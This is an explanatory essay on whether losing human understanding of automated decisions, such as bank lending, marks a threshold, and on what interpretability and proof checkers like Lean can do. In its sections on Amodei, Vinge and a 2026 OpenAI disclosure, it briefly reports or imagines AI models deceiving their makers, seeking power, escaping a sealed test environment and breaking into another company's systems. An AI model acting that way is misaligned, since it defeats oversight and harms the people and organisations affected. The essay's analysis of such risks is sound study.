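# Whether the loss of human understanding of automated decisions marks a threshold, and what interpretability can do about it

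## What does it mean to no longer understand an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes, or nearly makes, in place of a person. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) lists credit, medical treatment and the distribution of donor organs among the possible or actual uses. Many such systems rest on machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. Often nobody, including the makers, can explain in detail why the system reached a particular decision. Some writers hold that the loss of this understanding is a threshold, past which control, accountability or legitimate authority fails. Others reply that opacity comes in degrees, that it depends on who is asking and with what tools, and that better methods can reduce it. The disagreement is partly about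 facts and partly about the words "understand" and "threshold", each of which covers several things that can occur separately.

### Written rules and learned parameters

Programmers used to write all of a program's rules themselves. A bank's program might contain the line "refuse if repayments exceed 40 per cent of income", and anyone who can read that line knows why the program refused. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) calls this building an algorithm from the top down. In the bottom-up approach, it explains, a system starts with a few general principles and develops its own rules from large sets of sample data.

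A neural network, the commonest product of the bottom-up way today, has no such line. It consists of simple units in layers, and each unit computes something like

h = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are numbers arriving from the layer before, the w's and b are parameters, and g is a fixed function that bends the result. During training an algorithm nudges the parameters, over and over, until the outputs fit the examples. Developers choose the general design, the learning algorithm and the data. As Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out, they do not usually choose the values at which the parameters settle.

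They can print every one of those values, but the values explain little on their own. A parameter that links income to one unit in the first layer may raise the final score for one applicant and lower it for another, depending on the other units' outputs. Zednik adds that networks often learn to represent abstract properties that do not correspond to any single parameter. He imagines a lending system that has formed a category roughly like "foolhardy" from many data points and has put a former victim of a Ponzi scheme in it. No single weight represents that category, so a developer who wants to know why the system rated this person as risky has to find it, and a complete list of the weights is only a starting point.

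### Opacity, and to whom

Much of the later discussion starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process opaque to a person at a given moment if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik explains a relevant element as a step or state that the person could cite to explain another step or the output.

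A lending system can be opaque to an applicant but much less so to the engineer who built it. And a person who understood last year's version may not understand this month's. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) notes that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. So people can "no longer understand" a system even though they have lost no skill or knowledge.

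The definition is also demanding, since one missing element is enough to make a process opaque. By that standard, almost every complicated process is opaque to almost everyone, though missing only one detail usually makes no practical difference. Humphreys remarks in a footnote that readers can construct their own definitions of partial and full opacity, and most disputes about AI are about the partial kind. Which elements are relevant also depends on the person. One reader of a mathematical proof may need to see a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

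Humphreys then defines a stronger notion, on which a process is essentially opaque to X if it is impossible, "given the nature of X", for X to know all the relevant elements. He thought most simulations met this condition, because their computations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. Zednik reads the impossibility as practical, a matter of limited time, money and computing power, so better techniques would reduce it. It seems more useful to reserve the term "essential opacity" for opacity that a person could not overcome with any tools, given the limits of human minds. Whether any existing system is opaque in that strict sense is disputed. Wood and Rebera's distinction between opacity in practice and opacity in principle is similar, though their "in principle" also covers systems whose underlying mathematics nobody has worked out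 yet but someone still could.

A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) notes that human minds are also often opaque to each other in Humphreys's sense, and sometimes to themselves. It suggests treating such ignorance as a trade-off between the benefit of the output and the cost of examining the steps that led to it. On that view, a bank may leave a system opaque because finding out how it works is not worth the money.

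Humphreys's definition specifies for whom a process is opaque, but not why. Jenna Burrell, in a 2016 article that Besold and Uckelman summarise, named three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state withholds the workings. The second is a lack of technical training, since reading and writing code is a specialist skill. The third is a mismatch between how these algorithms compute and how people reason, which *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on AI in medicine, calls "cognitive mismatch". The computation is high-dimensional, meaning it weighs a great many quantities together, while a person reasons with a few named factors.

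The remedy depends on the source of the opacity. A court order can end secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for missing training. Neither removes the mismatch, which affects the developer as well as the applicant. The mismatch is therefore the only one of Burrell's sources that could amount to essential opacity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts her principle that different forms need different remedies and adds further forms, including opacity that arises when the supervised system behaves strategically.

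In practice, the sources of opacity overlap. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that the institution making the decisions controls how much technical opacity there is, because it picks the algorithm. The paper also argues that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones, and that opacity may help the institution avoid accountability. A bank may be right that nobody can follow its model, but it chose that model, perhaps over one that people could follow.

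### One refused loan, four abilities

Zednik borrows an example from Tomsett and colleagues. A bank's system takes an applicant's income, date of birth and home address, and returns a score for the risk of lending to her. Suppose the score is 0.794, which counts as high, and the bank refuses the loan. Someone who claims to understand this refusal might be claiming any of four abilities.

A person might be able to predict an automated decision without knowing any of the reasons for it. Anyone with a copy of the system can predict its output perfectly by running it, and a clerk who has entered thousands of applications may do fairly well from experience. Besold and Uckelman stress this gap between predicting a decision and explaining it. Telling an applicant that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" gives her a reason of a sort, but it explains as little as "because I said so" explains to a child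 who wants more sweets.

She might be able to explain it. An explanation, for present purposes, is an account of why the system produced this output and not another, which a stated audience can use. Besold and Uckelman set three conditions on a reason that is to serve as a practical explanation: it must be relevant to the purpose of the question, it must enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and it must be at least approximately true. They set the bar for truth low on purpose, because superseded scientific models, such as the early models of the atom, did explain things in their day. The cost is that an account can satisfy the hearer and still describe the wrong process. (Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for the degree to which an explanation describes the process that in fact produced the output.)

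Besold and Uckelman also conclude that nobody can determine on another person's behalf whether something is an explanation, since what each person knows is private. This is probably too strong. Taken literally, it would leave a regulator unable to set any standard for explanations. But a bank can find out whether applicants in general are able to use a given kind of notice, even if some individuals cannot.

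An explanation can address a system in general or a single decision, a distinction that Besold and Uckelman take from Wachter and colleagues. Before the decision, only the general kind is normally available. Explaining one decision also does not make it possible to predict others. An investigator might establish that a foreign place of birth raised one applicant's score and still be unable to predict the next applicant's score.

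Checking whether the refusal is right takes a further ability. A clerk who notices that the date of birth was entered with the day first, when the system expects the year first, knows that something is wrong with the result, even if she has no idea how the system uses age. A developer could trace the whole computation and still be unable to say whether the applicant would have repaid. Once the bank refuses a loan, nobody can observe whether that applicant would have repaid it, so the bank can compare the system's scores with actual repayment only for the people it accepted. "Right" also has several senses, since a refusal can be accurate but unlawful.

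Checking only a system's outputs can also mislead. Zednik retells a story he thinks is probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. The friendly tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of the tanks. Anyone who checked its answers against those photographs would have found them correct.

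The remaining ability is knowing what change would alter the decision. The applicant might resubmit the form with different figures and discover that another £3,000 of yearly income turns the refusal into an approval. She then knows what to aim for, but not why the cutoff is there or whether the bank ought to have refused her. Conversely, if the bank tells her that the system grouped her with foolhardy borrowers, she has some explanation but doesn't know what to do about it. The developer needs to know what to alter inside the system so that it stops grouping people this way. Zednik notes that changes to the intermediate states are likely to have wider and more systematic effects than changes to the inputs.

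### Who needs which

Zednik sorts these needs with a scheme from David Marr's 1982 book on vision, which set out several levels for explaining an information-processing system, each answering different questions. A function f from input states to output states describes *what* the system does. The regularity in the world that f tracks, such as one between real incomes and real defaults, explains *why* it does so. The states between input and output explain *how* it does so, and the physical parts that carry those states show *where*.

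Under this scheme, each party in the bank example needs to know something different. The clerk who types in the data needs the *what*: which fields to fill, in which format, and which number to pass on. The applicant needs the *why*, stated as facts about her life rather than variables in a file. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) ties this directly to her ability to contest the refusal, which is hard to do without knowing what it was based on. Whether the law entitles her to reasons is a separate question. A regulator also needs the *why*, but for checking the system, for instance to see whether it treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. The developer needs the *how*, and sometimes the *where*. Zednik concludes that making the system transparent to several of these people means examining the world it was trained on and does not require looking inside it, which the phrase "black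 box" tends to obscure.

The scheme simplifies by treating everyone in the same role alike, though one applicant may be an accountant and another unable to read a bank statement. But it shows that the claim that "people" can no longer explain automated decisions is ambiguous, since "people" could mean the applicant, the bank's staff, or everyone alive. Zednik accepts that only experts with sophisticated techniques may be able to explain some systems, and suggests that an expert witness could then protect the rights of a person who cannot learn the relevant facts herself. If that works, the applicant's failure to understand does not amount to a general loss of understanding. If no expert can explain the refusal either, an expert witness cannot provide that protection.

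### Three meanings of "threshold"

A threshold, unlike a gradual worsening, is a point at which consequences change sharply, become irreversible, or make continued use impermissible. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

The claim of a sharp change concerns how E varies with u, where u is the share of refusals that the bank's staff can explain and E is the share of wrongful refusals that nobody corrects. There is a threshold if E hardly changes until u has fallen to, say, 30 per cent and then rises sharply. If E rises steadily as u falls, things get worse without a threshold. A researcher therefore has to measure E at several values of u, on both sides of the suspected point. A single scandal at a bank where nobody understood the system can't show that there is a threshold, because it fits a steady rise just as well.

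An institution can pass a point of no return without any change in its error rate. A bank that has relied on its system for ten years may have let go the loan officers who could judge a file by hand, and may have stopped collecting the papers they used to read. Its refusals are no worse the day after the last officer leaves than the day before. To tell whether the bank could go back, we need to know whether the skills and records survive, what it would take to rebuild them, and whether any institution has managed it. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to expect difficulty. It argues that as organisations put large language models (the technology behind chatbots) into their administrative work, the models will displace steps that a person could have surveyed, and the organisations will redesign the process around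 the models. This forecast is plausible, but it does not show that the redesign would be irreversible.

Another kind of line is set by a norm. Judgement matures gradually, for example, but the law still sets an age of majority at eighteen. The claim that a bank may refuse someone credit only if it can give her a reason she can use is also about a line of this kind. Data on wrongful refusals help to decide where the line should be, but defending the claim requires an argument about what the bank owes her and why. A finding that E rises smoothly would not refute the claim, and a statute forbidding unexplained refusals would not be evidence that E jumps where the statute draws the line.

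## Why would losing understanding be a threshold?

### Wiener on understanding that comes too late

The arguments for a threshold are older than today's neural networks. In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a lecture on machines that learn, which *Science* published the next spring as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener granted that people might, in principle, comprehend the behaviour of any machine they build "sooner or later". His concern was that "later" might mean long after the machine had finished its task, or even generations afterwards, when criticism would come too late to prevent anything. He concluded that understanding has to develop at the same pace as the machine's performance.

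His main example was checkers (draughts). The simplest game-playing program gives each possible move a score by adding up weighted factors, something like

V = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (command of the pieces) + w₃ × (mobility) + …,

and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops between games, goes through the record of earlier games, and works out which weights would have fitted the wins best. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such a program could beat the person who had written it. It was tiny compared with a modern network, and its programmer could presumably have read all the weights in a few minutes. Wiener still held that it had escaped its maker's fully effective control, because its tactics might be quite unforeseen and it showed originality even in its weighting.

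His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that learns may act in ways its makers did not foresee, and some of these may be harmful.
2. People can prevent a harm only if they notice the problem, understand it well enough to choose a remedy, and act, all before the harm becomes irreversible.
3. Machines can act much faster than people can understand what they are doing.
4. So people may fail to prevent a harm even if they would have understood the machine eventually.

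Wiener gave no formula, but the second premise amounts to the condition

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(act) < T,

where T is the time from the start of the fault to irreversible harm.

An off switch helps only with the last of the three times. Wiener compared the operators of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. The operators may have a working switch and still not know "until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. There is nothing mysterious about how the factory works, but its owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

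### The same program, run faster

Some invented numbers show what the condition implies. Suppose a fault makes a bank's lending system approve loans to people who will not repay, and the bank fails once it has made 6,000 such loans. The staff need 10 days to notice the fault, 15 to find the cause and 5 to correct it, 30 days in total.

At 100 bad loans a day, T is 60 days and the bank survives. Then the bank advertises more widely and puts three times as many applications through the same program. Bad loans rise to 300 a day, T falls to 20 days, and the bank fails ten days before the correction is ready. The threshold is 200 bad loans a day. The bank crossed it without changing any of the program's weights, and each decision is as easy to explain as it was before. A more complicated program could also push the bank past the threshold, by lengthening the 15 days. On Wiener's argument, then,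 the danger depends on how fast people can understand the system relative to how fast it does damage, so no particular level of complexity marks the threshold.

The bank is safer if its staff can stop all lending first and look for the cause afterwards. With the same numbers, if they can stop one day after they notice something is wrong, they need 11 days instead of 30, and the bank can survive up to about 545 bad loans a day. The bank loses only some business during a pause, whereas a driver can't safely stop steering while she works out what is wrong with the car. If the bank can fully undo a mistake, as it perhaps can when it wrongly refuses a loan and grants it a week later, there is no deadline.

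People could also try to understand the machine before they switch it on. Wiener recommended something close to this. He said that if nobody can interfere with a machine once it has started, its makers should be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He doubted that this was always possible. A machine that learned to conduct nuclear war would have to learn from war games, since it could not learn from real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

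The less an institution's response times vary, the sharper the change the condition produces. If every fault takes 30 days to deal with, the bank catches all of them below 200 bad loans a day and none above. If half of the faults take 15 days and half take 45, the bank catches all of them up to about 133 bad loans a day, half of them between 133 and 400, and none beyond that. With many different response times, the share of faults caught falls gradually as the number of bad loans a day rises. So Wiener's argument gives a definite threshold for any one fault, but a bank's record over ten years might show only a steady worsening.

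### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had started work on his own learning checkers program in the 1950s (University of Alberta, *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*), replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction (reproduced in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who believed otherwise, he thought, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

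The objection that machines have no will is a fair answer to part of Wiener's essay. Wiener took seriously the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to rule mankind, and he compared an intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up directing his Roman master. That comparison is misleading if machines have no will.

But the argument about time does not need a machine with a will. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner programmed it to do. "Put in" is also ambiguous. The programmer of a learning checkers program puts in the rule for adjusting the weights, and the final weights follow from that rule and the games the program learns from. In this sense nothing new comes out. But the programmer need not have known the weights in advance, or been able to work out their consequences before the program moved. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions, which the machine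 derives by rule, are the ones Wiener thought people would discover too late.

Samuel did not change his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 paper.

People still make his argument. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) responds that such systems act on goals people give them, and that OpenAI's security was at fault. It may well be right about who was to blame, but it also says that these systems work extremely fast and sometimes act in ways nobody remembered to rule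 out, which is all Wiener's first and third premises require.

Samuel's reply is more useful on responsibility. If every intention in a machine comes from a person, there should always be a person who has to answer for what the machine does.

### Weizenbaum on programs that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought that in practice there often was no such person. His *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), which cites Wiener's article, contrasted two ways of building a program. Dendral, a chemistry program, and Mathlab, a mathematical one, were based on explicit theories. Programming errors aside, a user who thinks Mathlab is wrong is disagreeing with a particular piece of mathematics and can argue about it. But governments and armies, Weizenbaum wrote, relied on "enormous patchworks" of programming techniques that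 teams had strung together until they worked. He had in mind systems that selected targets in Vietnam and ran war games in the Pentagon.

Joseph Weizenbaum devoted the ninth chapter of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* to the difficulty of understanding programs. A University of St Andrews lecture slide on the book, from *What computers shouldn’t do*, uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. You may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move. With a large system, people may also not understand how the whole works. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, describes systems that have evolved into their present form and cannot be said to have authors. It quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that people have to take it on faith that other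 specialists know what they are doing and that the whole fits together.

Weizenbaum concluded from this that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", so there can be neither right nor wrong, and no basis for a challenge. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on ELIZA and its successors, quotes the passage, which dates from 1972. His reasoning seems to be that challenging a decision requires disputing the grounds for it, and nobody can state the grounds for what a patchwork program produces. On this view, nobody can dispute or defend the program's results. If being responsible for a decision means being able to defend it, or to give it up when someone raises a good objection, then nobody is responsible for these results.

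If a bank's rule is to refuse anyone whose repayments exceed 40 per cent of income, a refused applicant can argue that 40 per cent is too strict. She can't challenge the reasoning behind the decision if all anyone can tell her is that she scored 0.794.

But Weizenbaum overstates the conclusion. The applicant can still challenge the refusal by showing, for example, that the bank entered her date of birth wrongly. Responsibility can also mean having to compensate for harm. A bank that chose to use a system can be made to pay for its mistakes even if nobody there can explain them, much as a dog's owner can be made to pay for a bite. Samuel's point that people specify the rules supports holding them responsible in this way. However, no one is left who can give the applicant reasons for the refusal, and whether she is owed them is a moral and legal question.

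*The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum's view that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of "very robust theories". By this test a neural network resembles the patchworks, because its weights come from fitting examples rather than from a theory of, say, who repays loans. But researchers might be able to recover something like a theory from a trained network, so its incomprehensibility might be temporary.

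One reviewer of the book, in a review that Fujita (2023) reproduces, also thought the problem could be fixed. The reviewer called the difficulty of understanding programs a great shortcoming, but argued that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. The reviewer took from Weizenbaum a test of a competent manager, who understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. On this account, a manager who loses that understanding uses the program incompetently until they regain it.

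Weizenbaum also wrote in the 1976 book that computers ought not to make judicial or psychiatric decisions, even correct ones, because they would always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This objection, which is easy to confuse with his claim about incomprehensible programs, would apply even if everybody understood the program perfectly. It therefore does not support the idea that losing understanding is a threshold.

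Rosenberg argues that people who use computer systems they cannot explain, predict or trace have to cross "a threshold from reliance to unjustified trust". They can either redo the computer's work or accept its output uncritically. She adds that incomprehensibility depends on the context and on the standard that people apply. For example, an airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who try to modify it. So different people would reach her threshold at different points with the same program.

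She leaves out a third option, which is to record how often the output is right and trust it accordingly. Most people trust thermometers on this basis, with little idea of how they work. But a track record helps only where the outcomes can be seen, and a lender doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Experiments can measure how well human overseers do in practice, with or without explanations.

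### Vinge on the limits of prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the best-known description of a point past which people no longer understand what is happening. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that progress will be much faster once such intelligence drives it, and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent beings at shorter and shorter intervals. People's models of the future will then fail, he argued, because they come from a world in which humans do the inventing. He called this point the Singularity, and reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their galactic empires millions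 of years ahead, but now even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to a post-human age.

Vinge's claim is about forecasting. He describes the course of history as opaque, whereas an applicant who asks why the bank refused her wants to know about something that has already happened. A bank might be able to explain every one of its refusals and have no idea what lending will look like in twenty years. A chess player who cannot explain any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict with some confidence that it will beat him. Vinge's writers ran into their wall in 1993, before the machines they were worried about existed or had made any decisions to explain. Even a perfect method of explaining AI systems' outputs would not remove the wall, because knowing why a system did something is not enough to predict what later systems will invent.

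People control many things they cannot predict. Someone with a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without knowing tomorrow's weather. The difference matters because people tend to treat prediction and control as the same thing. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The University of Sydney article disputes this, and summarises Vinge's idea as an acceleration so rapid that humans can no longer predict or control it.

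Vinge also expected a loss of control, which he argued for separately. He imagined a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. While they consider a problem for one hour, the prisoner has about 114 years to come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. This is an extreme form of Wiener's problem. Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than ours "weakly superhuman".

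A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog, and he clearly doubted it. If people stood to some machine as dogs stand to people, extra time would not help them to understand it, and Wiener's "sooner or later" would be false. That would be essential opacity. Vinge offered only an analogy for it, though, and admitted that it was hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like. (The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has since tried to argue directly that people cannot fully explain advanced AI.)

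### Amodei on ignorance of powerful systems

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the most specific recent argument in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He starts from the fact that nobody designs, or understands in detail, the mechanisms that a model learns. He thinks many of the risks that worry people result from this opacity and would be much easier to deal with without it. His main example is that training might produce a model that deceives its makers. They cannot rule this out by questioning the model, just as the police cannot find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The model's answers have some value, but its makers should not rely on them.

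Amodei then forecasts that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He expects them to be central to the economy and national security and to act with a great deal of autonomy. He considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work.

Taken literally, this sets a very low bar. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic could already trace some of the steps a model took to reach an answer, so they were not totally ignorant. Amodei wants something closer to a medical scan, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. His argument supports this higher standard, because a few scattered facts about a model would not help anyone find a concealed tendency. But he does not say how high the probability has to be or which faults a scan may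 miss, so it is unclear where acceptable use would begin.

Amodei would bet strongly that interpretability, the research that tries to make models' workings understandable, will provide such a scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's own goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If his bet is right and the company misses its goal, the powerful systems could arrive three to nine years before the scan. Wiener's demand that understanding keep pace with performance would then apply to whole fields of research. Amodei supports export controls on chips partly because he thinks they could give democratic countries a lead of a year or two over China, and those countries could use some of that time to let interpretability catch up.

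Amodei also writes that the race between interpretability and model intelligence is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance makes it easier to find faults and improves the odds of a good outcome. This is compatible with calling ignorance unacceptable. A risk can fall gradually while someone still has to decide when it is low enough, just as the law sets an age of majority although people mature gradually. The acceptable level of risk should depend on what the system can do. A model that only suggests titles for reports needs much less scrutiny than the same model with access to a bank's accounts.

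Someone could accept Amodei's claims about deception and conclude that companies should give such systems little autonomy. Amodei doubts they will hold back. He compares slowing down AI companies to stopping a freight train with a toe, and thinks it would become just barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged. His case for the urgency of interpretability therefore depends partly on a prediction about how companies and governments will behave. If they did hold back, interpretability would still be valuable but less urgent.

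### What each argument would establish

Two of these arguments describe a sharp change in consequences. In Wiener's argument, the change comes when people take longer to respond than irreversible harm takes to occur, provided that they have to understand a fault before they can safely stop it. In Vinge's, the pace of progress changes, provided that machines more intelligent than people go on to build still more intelligent ones, ever faster. Neither argument gives a reason to think that the share of wrongful refusals that nobody corrects jumps once the bank's staff can explain fewer than, say, 30 per cent of its refusals. Wiener's bank crossed the threshold by processing more applications, and Vinge's Singularity comes from the machines' intelligence, whether or not anybody can explain them.

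Wiener's argument also concerns irreversibility, but of a particular harm, such as a bank failure or a missile launch. It does not show that people who have lost their understanding of a system cannot get it back, and his "sooner or later" suggests that they often can. Rosenberg comes closer to claiming that the loss is permanent when she warns of growing dependence on systems that people do not understand. This dependence would be a point of no return only if people who depend on a system also lose the ability to do without it.

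Weizenbaum and Amodei argue that some uses are impermissible. Weizenbaum's argument assumes that people are responsible for a decision only if they can state and defend its grounds. Amodei's assumes that testing a powerful system from the outside cannot rule out dangerous tendencies. These premises can lead to different verdicts on the same system. A simple lending program that only produces a score might not trouble Amodei much, but Weizenbaum would object if nobody could say what the score was based on. A highly autonomous system that gave a good reason for everything it did might seem to satisfy Weizenbaum, but Amodei would still want to know whether those were the real reasons.

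## Can people oversee decisions they cannot explain?

If oversight means being able to notice, judge and correct what an automated system does, a bank's staff might still oversee a lending system whose refusals they cannot explain. They could track how often its decisions turn out to be right and step in when that rate falls. How well this works depends on which outcomes they can see and on whether they can cope with problems they could not have predicted from the rate.

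### Trusting a record

Philosophers call the general idea reliabilism. On this view, a belief can be justified because it came from a process that usually gets such things right, even if the believer has no idea how the process works. Computational reliabilism applies the idea to computer models. A forecaster who can't follow every step of a weather simulation may still have good reason to believe its forecast for tomorrow, because its earlier forecasts were mostly right and independent models agree with it.

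A record of this kind describes a whole class of decisions. Suppose a bank knows that its system is right about 97 of every 100 applicants. This may be a good reason to keep using the system, but it does not show whether a particular applicant is one of the other three. To correct those three decisions, someone has to find them by judging individual files in some other way.

A system can also build a good record by using the wrong information, as in the story of the network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) describes a neural network that sorts images into cancer and non-cancer by using non-medical information encoded in them. Ratti sets two conditions for scientists to have control over a tool. The tool's behaviour must follow the standards of their field (tracking), and at least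 one scientist must be able to follow how it reached its result (tracing). Reliabilism offers a way to do without tracing. The cancer example is awkward for reliabilism because the network's high accuracy hides a failure of tracking. But doctors could discover that failure without tracing, by testing the network on images from a second hospital. A good record is therefore much stronger evidence if somebody has deliberately gathered it under varied conditions.

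An institution could make this more formal by having an inspector certify a system's behaviour without examining the model's internals. A certificate for the lending system might state that the risk score never rises when an applicant's income goes up and everything else stays the same, and that fewer than 2 per cent of borrowers who scored below 0.2 have defaulted. It would also name the version of the system and the kinds of applicant it covers. A regulator can read it without knowing anything about neural networks. However, the certificate covers only the properties somebody thought to list, and it lapses when the bank retrains the system. Testing alone also cannot establish a very low failure rate without a very large number of cases.

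### How a proof checker works

The strongest argument that people can oversee what they cannot explain comes from mathematics, where a computer can check each result. For this, mathematicians most often use Lean, a proof assistant described in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026). The user states a theorem in a formal language and writes a proof. Lean then checks each step against a small set of logical rules and rejects the whole proof if any step does not follow.

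Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as a program of that type. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. Checking the proof means checking that the function returns what its type specifies, which computers are good at.

Aryal gives a small theorem about whole numbers: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof has two steps.

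1. a ≤ c, because a ≤ b and b ≤ c.
2. a ≤ c + 1, because anything that is at most c is also at most c + 1.

The user types these steps as commands, and Lean expands them into a single program, the proof term. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks the proof term. If the user had written a ≤ c − 1 in the first step, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because this inequality does not follow from the assumptions.

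A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a professor, a student or a neural network wrote it. Someone who relies on the result therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the author. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the kernel's makers deliberately kept it small so that people can audit it. Even if a model with billions of parameters that nobody can interpret found the proof, its opacity does not affect whether the theorem is true.

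This allows people to rely on proofs that nobody could read. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude finished the project in eleven days and produced some fourteen million lines of verified code. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than five months. The theorem itself fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

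Formal checking can also help people work outside their own field. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) describes a problem whose solution needed topology, a field in which the paper's authors were not experts. They used Lean to check that the argument was sound, and colleagues with more Lean experience carefully examined the verification.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems.

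Lean had checked only some of the proofs. The model had formalised in Lean the ten results OpenAI released in August, according to the company's account in *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026). For the October release, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises formalisations of "many" of the proofs, with more to follow. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 156. In computer science and combinatorics, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) marks each family that has a formalisation. In number theory, Buzzard looked through thirty manuscripts and thought seven were significant. Lean had verified one, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

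The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen more. A sign error had invalidated the main argument of one withdrawn manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean check will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Readers can use the model's record to decide whether to trust the manuscripts only if that record includes its failures.

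Some of the complaints were about manuscripts that people could neither check nor follow. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. A Lean certificate would have settled whether the formal theorem was true, but it would not have made the paper easier to read.

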